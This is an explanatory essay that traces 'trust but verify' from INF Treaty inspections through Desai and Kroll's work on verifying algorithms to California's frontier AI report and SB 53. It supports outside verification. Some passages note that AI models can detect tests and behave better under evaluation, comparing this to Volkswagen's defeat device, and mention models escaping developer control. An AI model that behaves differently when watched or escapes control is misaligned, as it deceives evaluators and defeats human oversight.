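# "Trust but verify": Reagan's arms-control maxim in AI accountability and transparency

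## The proverb, Reagan and the inspections of the INF Treaty

"Trust, but verify" is a Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*, that US President Ronald Reagan made a motto of nuclear arms control. It advises acting on another party's word while checking it against evidence that party does not control. Reagan applied the proverb to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and to let each other's inspectors watch. Legal scholars borrowed the phrase in 2017 for software that makes decisions about people, and California's policy advisers did the same in 2025 for the most capable AI models.

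### How Reagan came by the phrase

Suzanne Massie, an American writer on Russian culture, privately briefed Reagan from 1984 to 1988. In The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014), she says she taught him the proverb over lunch just before he left for the 1986 Reykjavik summit. She told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and that, as an actor, he could learn this one in a minute.

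In May 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* had already named a young Leningrad dissident, Dmitri Shagin, as a possible source of the proverb. Massie had visited Shagin and asked him at length about Russian proverbs and jokes. Shagin later watched Reagan on television at the Washington summit and told the paper that "my words came out of his mouth". The two stories are consistent, though the saying is old and Massie could have heard it from many other Russians.

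The Reagan Library's *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), the official transcript, records the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's response when Reagan quoted the proverb at the signing on 8 December 1987. "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev said. "I like it," Reagan replied, and went on to describe the inspection teams that each side would station on the other's territory. According to the Los Angeles Times, the phrase did a good deal to placate conservatives who had deep reservations about the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, as The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recounts, and it took effect on 1 June 1988.

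### What each side could check

For more than thirty years American negotiators had asked Moscow for on-site inspection, in which one side's inspectors visit the other side's declared facilities under rules fixed in a treaty, but they rarely got it. Joseph Harahan compares the INF Treaty with an earlier agreement in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official history of the US agency that ran the inspections. The Stockholm Document of 1986, which let 35 states observe each other's large military exercises, led to five inspections in 1987. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the right to more than 340 in its first year.

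The system started with each government declaring its missiles, launchers and supporting equipment as of 1 November 1987, along with the bases, depots, factories and test ranges where it kept them. Each government updated the figures when the treaty took effect and every six months after that. It also had to report within 48 hours whenever it destroyed any of these items or finished moving them. A missile could lawfully be only at a listed place or in transit between two of them.

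Inspectors then checked whether the lists were accurate. In these baseline inspections, from 1 July to 29 August 1988, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and five West European countries. Wolfgang Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, reports that the results generally confirmed the declared data. Special teams also weighed and measured the missiles, and inspectors later used those measurements as their standard.

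After that, inspectors watched the destruction and made close-out visits to bases that had shut down. For 13 years each side could also make short-notice visits to both active and closed bases and depots. The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) limits these visits to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or a total of about 185 per side.

The timing of these visits made them hard to prepare for. According to Richter, a team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival at an agreed airport, but did not have to name the site until 4 to 24 hours after arriving. The host then had one hour to stop missiles and launchers from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the team there. Inspectors could stand at the exits and look into vehicles, containers and buildings large enough to hold a banned item. Only the escorts could take photographs, which they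 did at the inspectors' request, and each side received a print.

Inspectors who visited only occasionally could not tell what a factory made between visits, so each side also kept a permanent team of up to 30 people at the gates of one plant. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, the mobile three-warhead missile whose deployment had led to the negotiations. Votkinsk was hard to monitor because the treaty still allowed the plant to assemble a longer-range missile with a stage that looked, from the outside, like a banned one. Soviet inspectors went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Anything large enough to carry an intermediate-range missile had to leave through a single gate with one road and one railway line. The inspectors there could weigh and measure suspect loads, and up to eight times a year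 they could look at the missile inside a canister.

Inspectors recorded what they had seen and noted anything ambiguous, and their hosts could add comments. Only the two governments could judge compliance. Disputes went to a joint body, the Special Verification Commission. The treaty set no penalty for a false declaration, but a dissatisfied government could withdraw with six months' notice.

### One missile, from list to scrap

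The United States declared 120 deployed Pershing II missiles at three bases in West Germany. Soviet inspectors visited one of these, the American base in Schwäbisch Gmünd, on 4 July 1988. The inspection rules required their escorts to tell them how many missiles and launchers the site held and to give them a diagram showing where they were. The inspectors could then go around the site and count them.

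At least 30 days before destroying the missile, Washington had to tell Moscow what it would destroy, where, and which base the missile was coming from. The army had to withdraw one whole battery at a time, which kept the count simple. It had 25 days to finish the move, and afterwards it had to report where the missile had been at least every four days along the way.

Before the missile reached the destruction site, the Americans could take out the nuclear warhead and the guidance system. The treaty made no provision for counting or dismantling warheads, so the Soviet side had no right to follow the warhead after that. Its inspectors could follow the rest of the missile, and one of them recorded its type. If the crew was going to burn the rocket stages, the inspector also checked that they carried no instruments for collecting data, because a burn with instruments could have doubled as a test.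 The inspector then kept the stages in sight until the fire was out. The crew had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any nozzles and motor cases that survived, and crush or flatten the front section. They cut the launcher's chassis in half away from any assembly joint, so that nobody could simply bolt it back together.

An American representative and the Soviet team leader both signed the result. Once the base had no missiles left and its owner had announced its closure, Soviet inspectors had 60 days from the scheduled closure date to return and confirm that it had closed.

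The Soviet Union destroyed its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991, a few days after the last American missiles were destroyed, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), an archived text and history of the agreement. A US Navy captain and a Soviet colonel signed the report at the Kapustin Yar range. In three years the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and the United States had destroyed 846, including 443 cruise missiles and 234 Pershing IIs.

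### Why a ban is easier to check than a limit

Rose Gottemoeller, in *Looking Back* (2007), a retrospective on the treaty, argues that its global reach and total ban made it easier to verify. Under such a ban, a single missile found anywhere is a violation. If a treaty instead allowed each side 100 missiles, an inspector who saw one would need to know how many others existed to tell whether the limit had been broken, and a hidden stock could always make that count wrong.

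The INF Treaty was briefly harder to verify, because it also set ceilings for the period before all the missiles had to be eliminated. Twenty-nine months after the treaty took effect, each side's deployed intermediate-range missiles could carry no more than 180 warheads in total. Checking that limit required a full count of every type of missile and an assumption about how many warheads each missile carried. The negotiators agreed in advance to count every missile of a type as carrying the maximum number listed for that type, regardless of its actual load. From June 1991 the limit was zero, so the counting rule no longer mattered.

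Even with the ban, inspectors had to tell forbidden objects from permitted ones that resembled them. Cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships stayed legal, as did the intercontinental missiles at Votkinsk.

Satellites could photograph undeclared sites, which inspectors could not visit, but they could not see through roofs or into missile canisters, as inspectors could at declared sites. The treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, which arms controllers call national technical means, or to hide missiles from them. Up to six times a year, for at most three years, either government could also name one of the other's bases for longer-range mobile missiles. The other then had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters there and bring the missiles into the open so that satellites could photograph them.

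That restriction was partly an American choice. The United States had earlier called for inspection "anywhere, anytime", but retreated when it realized that the same right would open American sites to Soviet inspectors. The final text gives both parties the same rights, so each government had to weigh what it wanted to inspect against what it was willing to reveal. The short-notice teams had no access to either side's missile production plants, and no inspector could enter the launch sites that the two sides used for research rockets. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told the Senate, in testimony that Gottemoeller quotes, that there was no such thing as "absolute, 100 percent verification" and that the treaty relied on successive layers of procedure.

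### After the inspectors went home

The ban had no end date, but the inspections ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. The United States later accused Russia of building a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range, which Russia denied. In October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian noncompliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), both countries suspended their participation on 2 February 2019, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August.

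Even if the inspections had continued, they might well have missed the missile. The permanent team at Votkinsk was looking for ballistic missiles, and the short-notice teams could visit only listed sites. Both would have missed a new cruise missile that Russia built and tested elsewhere.

While the inspections ran, a disagreement about an object at a listed site was recorded in a signed report with measurements, comments from both sides and, if necessary, a photograph. After the inspections ended in 2001, an accusation rested on what one government's intelligence services had collected, and the other government could deny it without allowing an inspection. The Special Verification Commission could still meet, but it no longer received inspection reports signed by both sides. When a right to inspect expires before the promise it was meant to check, the promise stays in force but the parties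 have no agreed way to test it.

### Does checking mean not trusting?

An obvious objection to the maxim is that it contradicts itself, because a person who trusts does not check. Governments have at times acted as if they had to choose between trust and verification. George W. Bush's administration argued, according to Gottemoeller, that friends need no strict verification, and the arms treaty it signed with Russia in 2002 contained none. John Kerry, secretary of state under Barack Obama, defended the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran by saying that not a sentence of it depended on promises or trust.

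Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, a study of how the INF Treaty came about, accept that the objection describes most of the Cold War, when Washington demanded intrusive inspection because it expected Moscow to cheat. But they point out that inspection also exposes the side that lets the inspectors in. They define trust as a willingness to accept that vulnerability in the expectation that the other side will not exploit it. On this account, the trust that made the treaty possible was mainly Gorbachev's. In 1986 he told his negotiator at the Stockholm talks to accept on-site inspection, over the opposition of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. The chief of the General Staff accused the negotiator of treason. In 1987, without getting an equivalent concession in return, Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on these missiles depend on limits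 to Reagan's missile-defence programme, and then agreed to inspections of missile factories and depots.

Gorbachev may have had no choice, given the state of the Soviet economy. Wheeler and colleagues reply that his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985 faced the same economy and would most likely have chosen confrontation, which is plausible but counterfactual. Their own evidence raises a more awkward problem. In his memoirs Gorbachev called his meeting with Shultz in April 1987 a milestone, but at the meeting he complained of American "extortion", and afterwards he told the Politburo he was disappointed. Two months later he accepted the inspections anyway. He seems to have been betting that Reagan and the people close to him would not take advantage, rather than trusting the United States. That is still enough for the argument, because someone who expected to be exploited would have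 had little reason to let the inspectors in.

Inspection also persuades nobody unless the inspecting side has a little trust. Hardliners in Reagan's first administration assumed that when Moscow appeared to comply, it was hiding the real cheating somewhere else. Allan Krass, who wrote a book on verification in 1985, saw that under this assumption each inspection produces only a demand for more inspection and still greater distrust.

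The proverb is consistent if "trust" and "verify" apply to different things. Reagan and Gorbachev verified what inspectors could count and measure. They had to trust each other, or at least take a chance on each other, about what inspectors could not reach, including the warheads and any unlisted sites. Many people in both capitals had no such trust, and Wheeler and colleagues concede that the two leaders could not have won them over without the inspections, even if the leaders believed each other.

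## Desai and Kroll: why disclosing code is not enough

Reading a program's code may reveal little about what the program will do. Deven Desai, a law professor, and Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, addressed this problem in *Trust But Verify: A Guide to Algorithms and the Law*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology in 2017. The title comes from arms control, but the argument doesn't draw on it. The article is about software that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or who faces a tax audit, and it responds to scholars who wanted organisations to disclose how such software works.

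Desai and Kroll acknowledge funding from Google, whose search rankings were among the systems that critics wanted opened. This is a reason to read their policy advice warily, but it does not affect the truth of their central technical claim, which is a theorem.

### What disclosure was supposed to do

Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) was the best-known call for algorithmic transparency. The reasoning was that if a lender had to publish its code, an expert could read it and tell whether the lender treated applicants fairly. Desai and Kroll reply that disclosure often won't show this, and may leave the public wrongly believing it understands the system.

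A program is correct only relative to a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Desai's slides *Algorithms and The Law* illustrate this with programs meant to sort numbers. One that shuffles 5, 3, 4, 2, 1 will sometimes produce the right order by luck. Another sorts those numbers properly but crashes on 5, 3, 4, 1, 1 because it cannot handle a repeated number, so it is not a correct sorting program even though it never gives a wrong answer. Laws against discrimination contain no such specification, and legislators often leave them vague on purpose. An expert with the full code would therefore still need someone to say what counts as a violation.

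Experts also miss flaws in code they can read. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), which supplies much of the technical detail behind the argument, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in security software that much of the internet used. The code was public, but the flaw went unnoticed for two years, and even the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. Outsiders did eventually find it, which would have been harder if the code had been secret.

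### No program can check every program

Even a perfect reader with unlimited time could not always tell from the code whether a program will finish and return an answer or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this for every program and every input.

If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the procedure to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input, and then do the opposite. It would loop for ever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop at once if the prediction was "runs for ever". Given its own text, the contrary program would finish exactly when the procedure predicted that it would not, so the procedure would be wrong about at least one program.

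This "halting problem" rules out a general check for forbidden behaviour as well. Take a rule that a program must never print the word DENIED, and suppose a checker could always tell from the code whether a program would ever break it. Someone who wanted to know whether a program P finishes on an input x could write a short wrapper around it:

1. Run P on x, and suppress anything that P prints.
2. If P finishes, print DENIED.

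The wrapper breaks the rule exactly when P finishes running on x, so the checker could be used to decide whether P finishes, which is the halting problem. No procedure can solve that problem for every P and x, so the checker cannot exist. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

However, the theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, and a regulator usually has one program to examine. Many individual programs are easy to check. Desai therefore goes too far when he says that testing a program to show that it does not discriminate is "unworkable", though he adds that computer science has ways to reduce the problem.

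A regulator can ask for code that is easy to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that Rice's theorem applies to what a program does, not to how its code is built. But the way code is built can sometimes guarantee its behaviour. If no instruction in a lending program can reach the applicant's gender, directly or through other data, then gender cannot affect the result. Some programming languages prevent the kind of memory error that caused Heartbleed. Engineers at Airbus have used mathematical proof on flight software, and researchers have verified an entire operating-system kernel. All this takes planning and is expensive, which is why Kroll and colleagues want designers to think about oversight before they write the program.

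### Volkswagen's test mode

The usual alternative to reading a program's code is to run it on chosen inputs, but this reveals little about how it behaves on inputs nobody tried. Volkswagen exploited that gap with engine software in its diesel cars that used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure to detect when a car was on a laboratory test bench. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

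The official test followed a fixed driving pattern that Volkswagen knew in advance. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They tested the cars under conditions the manufacturer had not chosen, much as INF inspectors did not name the site until after they had landed.

### Evidence designed in advance

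Kroll and colleagues start with a modest goal, which they call procedural regularity. The organisation must fix and record one rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, then apply it to every case. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and nobody with an interest in the outcome may control any random numbers involved.

Desai and Kroll use two cryptographic tools to show that a decision followed a rule without publishing everything. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The organisation publishes a short code computed from a file, which reveals nothing about the file. It can later produce the file with a matching key, but it cannot feasibly find a different file that fits. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a statement about the committed file is true while revealing nothing else. If an agency has committed to a rule, a person's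 data and a decision, it can prove that applying the rule to the data gives that decision. Without such a proof, an agency could publish a meaningless code and later refuse to produce a matching file. A court might then assume the worst, but it would not know what the agency had done.

Their main case is the lottery through which the United States offers about 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the US government picks favourites, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who see a visa as a sign of secret collaboration. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management produced incorrect results. Publishing the code would not remove the suspicion, because the program apparently takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system. Every run therefore produces different winners, and an official could rerun it until the preferred names came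 up. Publishing the applications would expose the applicants.

### A lottery with ten applicants

Suppose a city has three subsidised flats and ten applicants, numbered 1 to 10. Before the draw, the city publishes separate commitments to its program, to each application, and to a secret number it has chosen from 1 to 10, say 4. It also gives each applicant the key to their own application. After both steps, an outside body draws a numbered ball in public, say 3.

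The program adds the two numbers, subtracting 10 if the total exceeds 10, and gets 7. It multiplies each applicant's number by 7, divides by 11 and keeps the remainder. Applicant 1 gets 7, applicant 2 gets 3 (the remainder of 14), and so on. Applicants 8, 5 and 2 have the three lowest remainders and win the flats.

Every applicant wins under exactly three of the ten possible totals, so each has a 3 in 10 chance. The city cannot steer the result because it fixed its number before the ball was drawn, and whoever runs the ball machine cannot steer it without knowing the city's number. A real system would use much larger numbers and a cryptographic function in place of the multiplication.

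Afterwards the city publishes the winning numbers and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications with these two numbers, produces those winners. Applicant 6, who lost, can use her key to confirm that the city entered her application unaltered. She can also see that the city made its commitments before the ball was drawn, and check the proof with standard software. She never sees the other nine files, the winners' names or the program. If she sues, a court can make the city open the commitments.

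An applicant in a pool of ten cannot tell whether the other nine exist. Kroll and colleagues warn that an operator could add invented entries and give a winning one to anyone it liked. To rule that out, they borrow further methods from electronic voting.

Suppose the secret program has an extra line that drops everyone from the city's northern district before the ranking. If four of the ten applicants live there, the other six share the three flats, and their average chance rises to 1 in 2. Applicant 5 is one of the four, so her flat goes to applicant 10, who has the next lowest remainder. The city fixed this rule in advance and applied it to everybody, so the proof is still valid. Volkswagen's software would also pass, because the same program and rule ran in the laboratory and on the road.

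Kroll and colleagues accept that procedural regularity does not make a rule good. Their tools can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been reversed. But somebody has to think of demanding that proof and say precisely what it must show.

### Public agencies, companies and informants

Desai and Kroll demand the most from governments, which must by law treat citizens even-handedly and can insist on checkable software when they build or buy it. Their demands on private companies depend on the industry. A carmaker already answers to regulators who can set requirements for its software, while a firm that sells online advertising may have little at stake beyond its reputation. The scheme is poorly suited to systems that change constantly, such as search rankings and spam filters, because a rule may be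 out of date before anyone has examined it.

Technical evidence also does little against people who set out to deceive. The article therefore proposes protecting whistleblowers and creating a public-interest cause of action, meaning a right to sue over deliberate wrongdoing in software design. California later included whistleblower protections in its law on AI companies.

### Replies from the defenders of transparency and audits

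The northern-district example also supports disclosure. Applicants who could read the rule would object to it at once, whereas the proof shows them only that the city followed it. Desai and Kroll make a strong case against relying on disclosure to establish that a program always behaves as its owner says. Their case is much weaker when applied to whether the owner chose an acceptable rule, which is what many of the critics were asking.

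Kroll and colleagues defend some secrecy, arguing that tax cheats would game a published audit formula and that lenders have trade secrets to protect. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, answer that such worries can mask self-serving behaviour by the decision-makers. Kroll and colleagues concede part of the point in a footnote, saying that gaming mainly threatens measures that are easy to change or only loosely tied to what the decision-maker wants to know. A lender that relies on annual income therefore risks less by disclosing that it does so.

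The dispute over audits is partly about how to read a Supreme Court case. An audit here compares the outcomes for different groups without looking inside the program. Kroll and colleagues rank it as the least powerful technical method, because it covers few inputs and does not explain the differences it finds. They also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as a reason to prevent discrimination at the design stage. In that case, the court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, argues that they misread the case because the ruling concerned action against identifiable people who had already taken the exam, and that an employer may still revise an algorithm for future applicants after an audit reveals bias. Kim also argues that bias often comes from the society that produced the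 data, so a well-designed program can still discriminate in ways that can be found only by examining its results.

That seems right, and it means audits and built-in proofs complement each other. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* supports audits as a way for officials and journalists to check companies' claims about their algorithms, but warns that inadequate audits can hide problems and shield badly designed systems from criticism.

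### What carries over to large neural networks

A chatbot's rules for answering come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's output fits its examples and ratings. The argument that disclosing code is not enough is therefore stronger now than in 2017, when Kroll and colleagues noted that a learning system's source code reveals the learning method but not the rule the system has learned. Publishing the weights discloses that rule, but nobody can reliably predict from them what the network will do.

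The halting argument applies less directly to neural networks. A network of fixed size that must stop after a set number of words always finishes, so in principle a checker could try every input. But if the network distinguishes 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of only 100 fragments. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. This means that every known general method, including those that don't try every input, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind language models, the memory needed for verification can also grow exponentially. A general checker is strictly impossible only for idealised systems with unlimited memory, which can imitate any program.

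AI agents that write and run their own programs bring back the original problem of checking arbitrary code. A gatekeeper that checks these programs faces the limit stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026). It can still be safe if it blocks whatever it cannot certify, but it will then block some harmless programs too.

Commitments work well for AI models too. A company could publish a commitment to a model's weights, so that an outside tester could later confirm that customers were using the model it had examined. This would expose a company that swapped models after the test, but not a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a particular answer came from the committed weights. However, Kroll and colleagues warned that their methods can be inefficient for some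 applications, and large models need an enormous amount of computation.

Some researchers now want to bring such privacy-preserving checks back to arms control. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres to verify each other's AI computing without exposing confidential information.

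## The California report and SB 53: what companies disclose and who checks it

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits of the most powerful AI models. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state Board of Frontier Models. Lawfare reports that Newsom shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but thought the bill too sweeping and badly matched to the pace of technical change. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, quotes the veto message, in which Newsom objected to a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

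Newsom then asked three people for a report on what the state should do: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group circulated a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and published the final version on 17 June.

### What the working group meant by the phrase

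In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) offer principles for lawmakers without endorsing a particular bill. They call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that developers know the most about their models, so the state should draw on that expertise while "ensuring claims can be independently validated". Like Desai and Kroll, they consider disclosure necessary but often not enough.

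The report does not mention Reagan, the INF Treaty or arms control. Its main case studies are the internet, consumer products and energy, with shorter ones on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Its definition is also much looser than the treaty's. The INF negotiators specified who could visit which site, at how many hours' notice, and what they could open, while the report's phrase "independently validated" leaves lawmakers to settle all of those details.

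### Tobacco, oil and the case for outside checks

The group's main argument draws on two industries that knew more than they admitted. By the 1950s independent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the link. But the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to disclose the evidence, and a 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

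The oil industry's case is similar. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. An engineer later warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

These cases support forced disclosure better than they support outside testing. In both, independent scientists had already reached the conclusions that the companies were hiding, so a shortage of outside research was not the main problem. The argument for outside access is stronger for AI. A doctor can study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's.

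Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and risk frameworks, which tobacco companies never did. Bommasani and colleagues agree that the two industries' motives may differ, but say it is too early to tell whether AI companies will do what they have declared.

The California report also cites evidence about AI companies. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for what they did about those risks, and 15% for the effects of the models after release. The index relied on reports that the developers submitted, so a high score would have shown that a company disclosed a lot, but not that its disclosures were accurate.

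This is why there is interest in third-party assessment, by people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. The report gives three reasons for it: thousands of outsiders are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs; they come from more places, professions and social groups, so they notice things developers miss; and they have no stake in the result.

That independence is hard to combine with access. A developer normally lets outsiders test an unreleased model only under a contract, which makes them second parties by the report's own definition. The group's partial remedy is to have companies disclose how much time and access their evaluators had, whether the company paid them, and what it barred them from saying. Even full access has limits, because models can often detect tests. If a model behaves better during a test, an honest evaluator would still get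 misleading results, much as regulators did when they tested Volkswagen's cars.

### The instruments the report recommends

Companies would publish information about their training data, safety practices, security, pre-release testing, and how people use their models after release. A safe harbor would protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this protection in an open letter in March 2024.

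Whistleblower protection would cover employees who report dangers. Existing laws mostly protect people who report violations of law, but a company might release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. The group suggested that protection might cover reports of such policy violations too.

Through incident reporting, the government would learn what goes wrong after release. The group wanted compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Because trivial reports had overwhelmed other reporting systems, the group advised starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it as evidence came in.

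### How the audit went into the bill and came out

Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, which he expanded in July 2025. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new version as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach by requiring the largest companies to make disclosures.

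On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed going further, with amendments requiring every large developer to undergo a yearly third-party audit. The duty would not start until 2030, to give what the committee called a nascent industry time to grow. The auditor would have checked only whether the company followed its own safety protocol, not whether the protocol was any good, which was also the limit of the proof in the flat lottery.

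A later amendment removed the audit, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. As enacted, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) differs from the July bill in several other ways that matter for checking companies' disclosures.

| Subject | Bill as amended on 8 July 2025 | Law as signed |
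|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Publish their results, their access, whether they were independent, and any limits on what they could disclose | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
| Risks from models the company uses internally | Publish the assessments | Send the state a confidential summary |
| Loss of control of a model | An incident if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | An incident only if it causes death or injury |
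| Theft of model weights | Always an incident | An incident only if it causes death or injury |
| Contracts that stop outside assessors from warning the authorities | Prohibited | No rule |
| Casualties that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. The deleted rule on contracts would have let a paid evaluator take a serious concern to the attorney general regardless of the terms of its agreement with the developer.

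The law's opening findings borrow from the report's summary, with some telling cuts. The report presented the benefits of greater transparency as "part of a trust-but-verify approach", and the law lists the same benefits without that phrase. The law also omits third-party evaluations, which the report had named as a key instrument alongside whistleblower protections and public information.

### What the law requires

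SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Bommasani and colleagues had advised against using computing power alone, and against thresholds based on company size, because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential models.

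The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

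A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, follow the framework, and review it every year. It must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. The law doesn't set a minimum for that use, so a company that uses no third parties could apparently comply by saying so.

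Every covered developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. They may black out trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

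Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send reports, but the office has to review only those from developers.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or colleagues with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The act does not list journalists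 or outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to.

These rules close the gap the working group noticed. Large developers are now legally required to follow their own frameworks, so an employee who reports a breach of company policy may well be reporting a breach of the law.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only large developers face penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them. Unlike the INF Treaty, SB 53 sets a penalty for false statements, but it lacks the treaty's inspectors.

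### Is disclosure enough to implement the maxim?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and said the bill put "trust but verify" into practice through disclosure. Disclosure plausibly lets outsiders verify some claims. When a company publishes its framework, journalists, researchers and competitors can hold the company to it, and anyone can test whether a released model matches its developer's claims.

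Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the July version. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. The committee's analysis summarises the usual argument against such rules, that the evidence of danger is still thin and early safeguards could stifle useful work. SB 53 partly addresses that argument, since it is mainly a way to collect evidence and lets companies choose their safeguards.

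Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes the opposite complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes the working group's conclusion from the tobacco case that "transparency alone is insufficient".

Suppose a large developer releases a model and reports that, in its tests, the model gave novices no meaningful help with making a biological weapon. But its staff stopped testing after two days, although the company promised two weeks in its framework, and the summary omits several worrying answers from the model. The company also states in its published report that an outside firm was "involved", which is true, because the firm reviewed the list of questions.

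Nobody outside the company has a right to see the test records. The Office of Emergency Services gets no report, because no incident has occurred and the summaries it receives concern internal use. An outside researcher could repeat the tests on the released model, but might breach the terms of service and has no safe harbor. The attorney general could sue over the false statement and the company's failure to follow its framework, but only if someone first suspects a violation. The remaining ways for the violation to come to light are an employee coming forward or a disaster.

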